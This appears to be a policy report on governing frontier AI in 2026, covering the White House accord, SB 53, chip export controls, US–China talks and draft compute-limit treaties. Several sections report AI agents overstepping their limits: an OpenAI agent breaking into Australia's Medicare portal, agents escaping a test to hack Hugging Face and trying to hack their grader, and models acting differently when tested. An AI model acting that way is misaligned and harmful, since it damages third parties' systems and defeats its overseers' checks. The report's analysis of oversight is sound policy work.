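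On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. First, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

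The audit terms are weaker than they appear. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with undemanding controls could therefore still pass. The findings go to the company's own board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and no penalty for a company that skips the audit. Consumer protection law might apply if a company falsely told customers that it had passed an audit, but it would punish only the false claim.

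*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start". The text says that laws may eventually be needed, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Foreign governments gain little from any of this, because they have no right to see the audits and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

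### How far one country's rules reach

A government can influence companies abroad by making compliance with its rules a condition of entry to its market. The EU has considerable power to do this because its market has about 450 million people. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to meet the AI Act's duties. Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds it. A year earlier, Meta had withheld a new model from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. China's rules put even less pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their services there.

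Control over market access also gives a regulator little power over a model that a company keeps for its own use. SB 53 covers these models better because it requires risk summaries that include them, but California can impose that requirement partly because so many of the laboratories are based there.

Laws also spread by imitation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature had passed its own bill before California's, but the governor had it rewritten to follow California's model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and sees an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

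So far this is mostly evidence that American states copy one another. Canada's proposed AI law died when parliament was prorogued, even though the government behind it was sympathetic to regulation (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). A country may also copy a statute without having a capable regulator, which was the recurring problem in the money-laundering and aviation assessments.

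A company may also apply one country's rules everywhere because running separate systems is expensive. If an Illinois auditor persuaded a developer to improve its monitoring of agents, people in other countries would probably benefit too. Chinese content rules have spread in this way. Copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 downloaded abroad in 2025 still avoided some topics that Beijing censors. But within about a month, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the restrictions.

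Companies can easily separate other duties by country. A developer can file an incident report in California and file nothing in Australia. Faveri and colleagues also warn of "regulatory venue shopping", in which international companies take advantage of differences between national rules. For instance, a company could run its riskiest tests wherever the law requires the least disclosure about them.

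### Chip controls

A country can use export controls to impose limits on other countries without their consent. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has loosened and tightened the limits several times. Chinese laboratories have legally avoided these controls by renting the chips in data centres in other countries.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data-centre company in Malaysia that wanted such chips for a large Chinese customer would need a US licence, even though the chips would never enter China.

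The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Few of the penalties in earlier sections could slow a national AI industry this much.

But the controls constrain China without holding it to account, because China never agreed to them and the United States alone decides who gets a licence. China also cannot regain access to the chips by limiting its training runs or admitting inspectors, because the controls do not depend on how safely Chinese companies behave. China has no matching right to restrict American companies' computing power or to learn how they use it.

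China has instead looked for leverage of its own. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that many electronics makers need. It suspended most of the controls the next month as part of a trade truce. Each country showed that it could hurt the other, but neither gained any assurance about the other's AI.

The controls could still support a treaty that made access to chips conditional on keeping to a training limit. American officials already have a licensing system, and the new rule gives them a reason to learn who rents large amounts of computing power. But the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to deny chips for other reasons, and by then China might make enough of its own chips that access would matter less.

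### The breach in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government later tabled in parliament.

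OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI explained that the model had made the server follow its instructions without an account or password and had read parts of internal files. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records. Agency staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

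| Stage | Time taken | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | A duty to monitor agents as they work |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A designated government contact |

None of the AI laws above appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. SB 53 requires reports only to California, and only about incidents that meet its definition. When a model escapes its developer's control, the incident meets that definition only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials had already decided that another OpenAI incident, in which agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company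 Hugging Face, fell below this threshold. The Medicare breach probably did too. Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report it, Australia might have learned only that some incident had occurred at an unnamed company.

New York's 72-hour rule and the Illinois law had not taken effect. The EU's incident rules concern severe harms, mostly from models already on its market, and the reports go to Brussels. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold. This requirement does not help when an organisation is unaware of a breach and the only company that knows about it is on another continent.

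Australia's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also faulted the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not alert ministers early enough to the wider importance of the case.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted the review's 18 recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting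 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), supports criminal liability for the people in charge because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work.

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for the June breach. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law.

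### What a treaty duty would have changed

A duty to warn other countries has a good precedent. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a state to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The convention entered into force in October.

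A similar AI treaty would bind the United States, which would then have to pass a law requiring OpenAI to report to an American agency. If OpenAI had been given 72 hours from 12 August to report, and the agency had taken one more day to alert a designated office in Canberra, Australia's leaders would have known by about 16 August, five weeks earlier than they did.

Even so, 58 days of the 92-day delay before the prime minister's office heard about the breach would remain, because OpenAI did not record the breach until August. A reporting deadline does little about incidents that a company has yet to notice. To shorten the delay further, the treaty would have to make companies monitor their agents closely, including internal ones. It would also need a lower reporting threshold than SB 53's, since this breach injured nobody, but one high enough to exclude minor events such as individual failed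 logins.

Without a treaty, an Australian statute could still achieve much of this for companies that do business in the country, such as OpenAI. The statute would be much harder to enforce against a developer with no Australian customers or staff. A treaty would let Australia complain to the developer's government and hold that government responsible if it had failed to pass or apply the necessary law. The outcome would then depend on whether the treaty provided a judge and a penalty. The nuclear accident convention, for example, has no penalty of its own.

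Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He renewed his call for global standards days later, after news that AI agents had also hacked American government websites (The Queenslander, 2026, *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack*). The incident channel that the United States and China announced that month would not have helped, because Australia is not part of it.

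### Citizens and foreign governments

AI laws in the EU and California give residents real protections. A European regulator can inspect a dangerous model and take it off the market. Under California's SB 53, residents can read a company's safety framework, employees who report serious dangers have legal protection, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published promises. But these laws mainly protect the public as a whole, and SB 53 does not give a person harmed by a model a claim for compensation.

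Foreign governments get only the information part of accountability, and they get little of it. Australian or Chinese officials can read the frameworks that American companies publish, which tell them what the companies say they will do. More revealing material, such as incident reports and information about the risks of internal models, goes confidentially to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. China's security assessments go to Chinese regulators. Ziosi expects many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but none of these laws entitles a foreign government to receive them.

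The laws also apply different standards. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be subject to the EU's stricter duties if its developer offered it there, but it would fall below California's threshold. Chinese regulators might approve the same model because its answers are accurate and politically acceptable, without assessing the risks that California's law covers. No government can require another country's regulator to explain a decision. Because these laws regulate companies, they don't cover most of what governments build for their own militaries and intelligence agencies.

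### Experiment or competition?

The argument for letting countries and states set their own AI rules is strongest while nobody knows which rules work. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

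American states are already trying different AI laws. By 2029 it should be possible to see whether Illinois's audits find problems that California's reports miss, and whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces useful warnings or hasty ones. National and state legislatures have also moved faster than treaty negotiators. California passed SB 53 only a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill.

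Competition has weakened some of these laws, though. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, found that industry lobbying had diluted SB 53. Amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, kept assessments of internal models out of public view and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. The last change matters more now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems without injuring anyone. According to CSIS, the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it worries about holding back the industry. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework, but it had not become law by July.

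A country without a leading laboratory faces a different pressure, which is to attract one. Australia's review recommends stronger rules but also urges the government to keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research and training there, on the theory that their presence gives Australia leverage. The companies could equally gain leverage over Australia by threatening to leave.

The events of 2026 do not fit a simple race to the bottom. Illinois added audits after California had passed a law without them. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026). Australia is planning penalties in response to a breach whose direct effects its prime minister called minor. Visible incidents seem to lead to stricter rules, at least for a while.

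All these additions are fairly cheap for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Publishing a framework, hiring an auditor or reporting a breach does not make it lose its lead over rivals. A limit on training might, but none of the laws in the table sets one. A government that imposed such a limit alone would bear the whole burden and would have no right to find out whether other countries had used the time to catch up.

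## The US–China talks of 2026 and proposals for reciprocal limits

China is the country most likely to catch up with the United States during a slowdown. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither has promised in writing to limit what its developers build.

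### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese officials had already held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Because the new dialogue began under economic officials, a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt it.

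Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Publicly, Trump showed less interest. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

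The visit still produced two written commitments. The White House published its version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's government published its own a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Each announces a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and China promised it "in November".

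On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in the same speech he said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. Six days later the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

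The US and Chinese accounts of the meeting overlap only loosely. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails", though they "didn't get into the definition". China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The same account records that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua could have recorded an agreement on AI in the same way, but it presented the AI sentence as Xi's own view.

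| Subject | In both governments' September statements? | What one side added |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Yes | Bessent expects it to cover the testing of models before release |
| Incident channel | Yes | Bessent wants prompt warnings of serious incidents |
| Human control of AI | No | Xi called for it in Washington and Shenzhen |
| "Minimum guardrails" | No | Trump announced them in an interview, undefined |
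| Humans in military decisions | No | Bessent announced an agreement on television |

The military agreement would be the most important of these if both governments confirmed it. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting does not mention this. Bessent described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering the launch of a major operation. A commander who launched a swarm of drones and let them choose their own targets would satisfy the second version but break the first. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By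 contrast, both governments published the commitment Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The two governments do not appear to have held another session of the dialogue since September. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described a session as due, and neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the US government may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

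### What an incident channel can do

Suppose a group of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and spread through Chinese hospital networks. A quick warning from the United States would help China shut down the affected computers and might stop it from mistaking the accident for an attack. Both countries would benefit, so neither would need the threat of a penalty to warn the other.

But the US government would have to know about the escape first. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and under the White House accord, auditors report their findings to company boards. Unless a law makes companies report such incidents quickly to a federal agency, Washington can pass on only what they choose to tell it. China's government would likewise depend on what Chinese developers told it.

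The channel also has no published standard, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in 1971, eight years after setting up a crisis hotline, by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement could similarly require each side to report the loss of control over an AI agent that attacks foreign computers. Without a list of reportable incidents, a government that stayed silent could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report.

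No one is responsible for judging whether a warning came too late, and there is no penalty for failing to give one. The channel therefore provides some of the information that accountability requires, but none of accountability's other three parts. That information is also limited to accidents, since a government secretly breaking a limit on AI would be unlikely to tell its rival.

A channel also works only if the receiving side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular contact between officials might make a refusal less likely. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argues in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that working-level talks and crisis procedures could make the relationship less dependent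 on the two leaders. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which could matter more than the AI channel if an incident looked like an attack.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to go much further and control how fast AI advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI has begun to speed up its own development, and it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

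The essay proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because rivals that agree to hold back a product may break competition law.
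3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

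This is a national-first route, since Congress could pass such a law without asking China. The law would also help in carrying out a later treaty. A president who promised China that American laboratories would slow down would need the legal power to make them do it, and evaluators already working inside those laboratories could supply evidence that they had. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also moved toward a national-first approach. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start at home.

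A country that slows down alone, though, can gain only as much time as it has lead, unless it also slows its rival. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and a new law delays the Americans by 12 months. If Chinese developers keep their pace, they will reach the critical level four months before the Americans.

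This helps explain why Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. If the controls held Chinese developers back by six months in the same example, the United States would still be two months ahead after its own delay. But looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. The controls that make it safer for the United States to slow down first therefore also make the third step harder to negotiate.

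In September, Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that governments begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with alerts. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves but has no inspection system, so verification would be the most valuable addition.

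### Who sets the terms

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects that an AI company should not design the rules for its own industry. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already follows, and Anthropic could abandon its voluntary commitments if they became inconvenient.

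Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but governments require those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply to join the company they are checking. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in that company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

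Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and the November principles would make them a legal requirement, which answers part of the objection. A legislature could answer more of it by charging developers a fee and letting a public regulator choose and pay the evaluators. Congress would still have to resist the kind of company lobbying over details that weakened California's SB 53.

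Even evaluators whom Americans trusted might not convince China. Its government would have little reason to believe a team that an American company had admitted or an American agency had hired.

### Agreeing when to brake

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two rivals could agree in advance on warning signs and on what to do when one appeared, because both would lose if AI escaped human control or helped someone cause a biological catastrophe. Shlomit Wagman, who has worked on anti-money laundering and chaired the FATF's risk group, advises against trying to negotiate a permanent speed limit or shared values.

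Possible signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before it arrived, because acting afterwards might be too late.

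Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that states are better off complying. A heavy penalty could make up for mediocre detection, as in the first section's model.

Finding someone to impose such a penalty is harder. Even the FATF has never listed the United States. In a pact between two superpowers, each side would mainly punish violations by ending its own restraint or withholding supplies such as chips or rare earths. The United States already denies China many advanced chips, so it would have to sell China more of them while China complied to have more to withhold.

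### One warning sign, step by step

A limit could be tied to the share of AI research that AI can do by itself. The two countries could agree on a secret set of 200 research tasks, each of which would take a skilled person about a day. A developer would have to brake if its best model, including any internal one, completed half of the tasks unaided while the developer's monitoring caught less than 95 percent of the sabotage that evaluators planted. The second condition tests whether safeguards are keeping up. Under the brake, the developer could not use AI agents to develop its next model, or start a larger training run, until its monitoring passed.

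Evaluators inside the company would run the tests, and they would have to allow for chance. If a model completes 90 of the 200 tasks, its score is 45 percent, but its true success rate could easily be from about 38 to 52 percent. With 2,000 tasks, the range would narrow to about 43 to 47 percent. The company could also lower the score by giving the model less computing power in the test than in normal use, so the rules would have to specify the testing conditions. The model might also perform below its actual ability. Some models have behaved differently when they detected signs of a test, and Wagman's other warning signs include manipulation of tests.

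Suppose an American model reaches the agreed level. The evaluators tell an American regulator, which confirms the result within, say, three days. The regulator then alerts China through the incident channel. It need only report that a developer has reached that level, since the company's name and methods could help China catch up. The regulator also orders the company to stop the forbidden work and checks its computing records to confirm that it has. No federal statute clearly gives an agency that power, so Congress would have to create it.

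China would need matching arrangements. Its 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover models that a company keeps for internal use. Officials could probably stop a Chinese company's work with an informal instruction, but the United States could not see whether they had done so. A published order naming the banned activities would be easier to check. Either government could also tell its evaluators to stay silent, so each side would need some evidence that did not come from the other's regulator, such as independent records of large-scale chip use.

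The countries would also have to decide whose companies must stop. If every developer in both countries had to stop when the first one crossed the line, the United States would keep its lead, and China would probably object. If each developer stopped only when it reached the line itself, Chinese companies could catch up while American ones waited. The United States would then be trading its lead for safety, and an American company close to the line would have a strong reason to hide its results. A compromise might let the follower advance for a fixed period before everyone stopped, but either government seems unlikely to accept even that unless it thought the danger was close.

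### Would either leader slow down?

The sceptics have plenty of evidence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that before the September summit, Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's emphasis on human control, but Xi has not offered to limit Chinese developers either. Bessent still describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

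China has also been building support elsewhere. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Agreeing to American-style limits might disappoint some of these partners.

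Even so, positions have moved a little. The Atlantic Council article *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also cautions in its full title against counting the two leaders out. Within eleven days of its publication, Trump's government had agreed to an incident channel, and by November Trump was endorsing minimum guardrails. Nuclear arms control also began with modest measures, and Baker found that its strong verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Wagman's pact would require less of the two leaders than an immediate slowdown, because they would not have to act until a warning sign appeared. A president who believed the danger was imaginary could sign it and expect never to have to slow AI development.

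So far the evidence favours the sceptics. Arms control advanced when governments wrote down what each side had to do, and after three summits the United States and China have not even published a list of incidents that require a warning. Such a list would not reduce either country's lead, so it would be an easy test of whether the dialogue is serious. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

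## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI and how compliance would be checked

While American and Chinese officials talk, researchers outside government have drafted complete treaties. One design would let companies keep training larger models as long as auditors found the risk acceptable. Another would stop large training runs, for decades if necessary. Both would need the United States and China to take part, and both depend on checking what happens inside data centres that mostly belong to private companies.

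### Auditing large models or banning them

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to pass audits before its developer could continue. The proposal doesn't specify this threshold, which national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise. These institutes or other public bodies would examine each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, governments would have to make the developer pause. Unlike the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, the treaty would ideally cover military models too.

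Developers have mostly volunteered their models for testing by the institutes. National legislatures would therefore have to make the audits compulsory, give an official the power to halt a training run, and require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing those customers use.

Like Amodei's embedded evaluators, the audits may not convince a rival. The most intrusive tests require security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. The tests are also immature, and Britain's institute has warned that they cannot certify a system as safe.

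Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP but could carry out smaller ones freely. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and requires monitoring of nearly all AI chips.

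*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has the same caps but distributes power differently.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Audits above a threshold still to be set | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
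| International body | Network of national institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | Technical body under a US–China council, with a veto for each | New agency under a 15-seat council that usually decides by majority |
| National law | Compulsory audits, power to pause training, reporting by cloud companies | Ban on large runs and some research, chip registration, an agency that can impose penalties | Much the same as Scher and colleagues |
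| After a breach by a state | No penalty specified | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | The same measures, by majority vote |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each medium-sized run in writing, at the site. Under the book's proposal, a run would count as approved unless the agency objected within 30 days, a deadline it could extend. The agency would keep what it learned confidential unless it found a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues' technical body would pass information about each declared run to the American and Chinese governments.

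The research restrictions would be especially hard to write into American law. Since 1946, US law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. A ban on sharing certain AI methods would raise the same question for a much larger industry.

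### A 90-day run on 10,000 chips

Imagine a company that trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume that the company gets 40 percent of their full output. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run uses

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 31 times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. The company would pass that cap in just under three days, and it would need advance approval for any run longer than about 42 minutes.

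Whether the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require audits of the same run depends on the compute threshold the institutes choose. The run would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 29 days and need audits, but it would need none if the institutes adopted California's 10²⁶. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start their controls at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap on training because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. Under the proposal, their owners could keep running them but could not train them much further.

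An inspector who counts 10,000 chips learns only that they could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The operator might use them that whole time to answer customers' questions with an existing model, which the ban allows. Inspectors therefore need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are used for.

### Finding the chips

A chip inventory is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print them. China is developing its own supply chain, but for now manufacturers' sales records would give most governments a good starting list.

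Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each government would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites and register its chips. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had overseen its destruction. Taiwan would find it hard to sign because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement with the United States and the IAEA under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

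They would search for the largest clusters first.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The times are shorter than in the previous example because Scher and colleagues assume less precise, faster arithmetic. The schedule is just fast enough to find each cluster before it could finish a banned run, except for the very largest clusters, which are hard to hide. The schedule also shows that the 120-day deadline in the treaty text is optimistic for small clusters.

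Chips that are already missing from official records are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even a register that covered 99 percent of ten million chips would omit 100,000, enough to pass the cap within three hours if they were used together. At 700 watts each, those chips would need at least 70 megawatts in one place, which satellites could detect. Smaller groups of chips would be much harder to find, though also harder to combine for training.

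### Checking what the chips do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of chips. Some have variants at different stages, so the table gives only the main examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough estimates from power use, analysis of trade data |
| Needs engineering | Chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, software that locates chips |
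| Needs research | Secure counters inside chips, records that prove how a developer trained a model, remote shut-off |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only if several governments approve |

The verification methods that are ready to use can show that a data centre exists and roughly how heavily it is used, but most of those that could prove what it is computing still need research. Scholefield and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025, ranking customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible form of verification and hardware-based checks as the least feasible.

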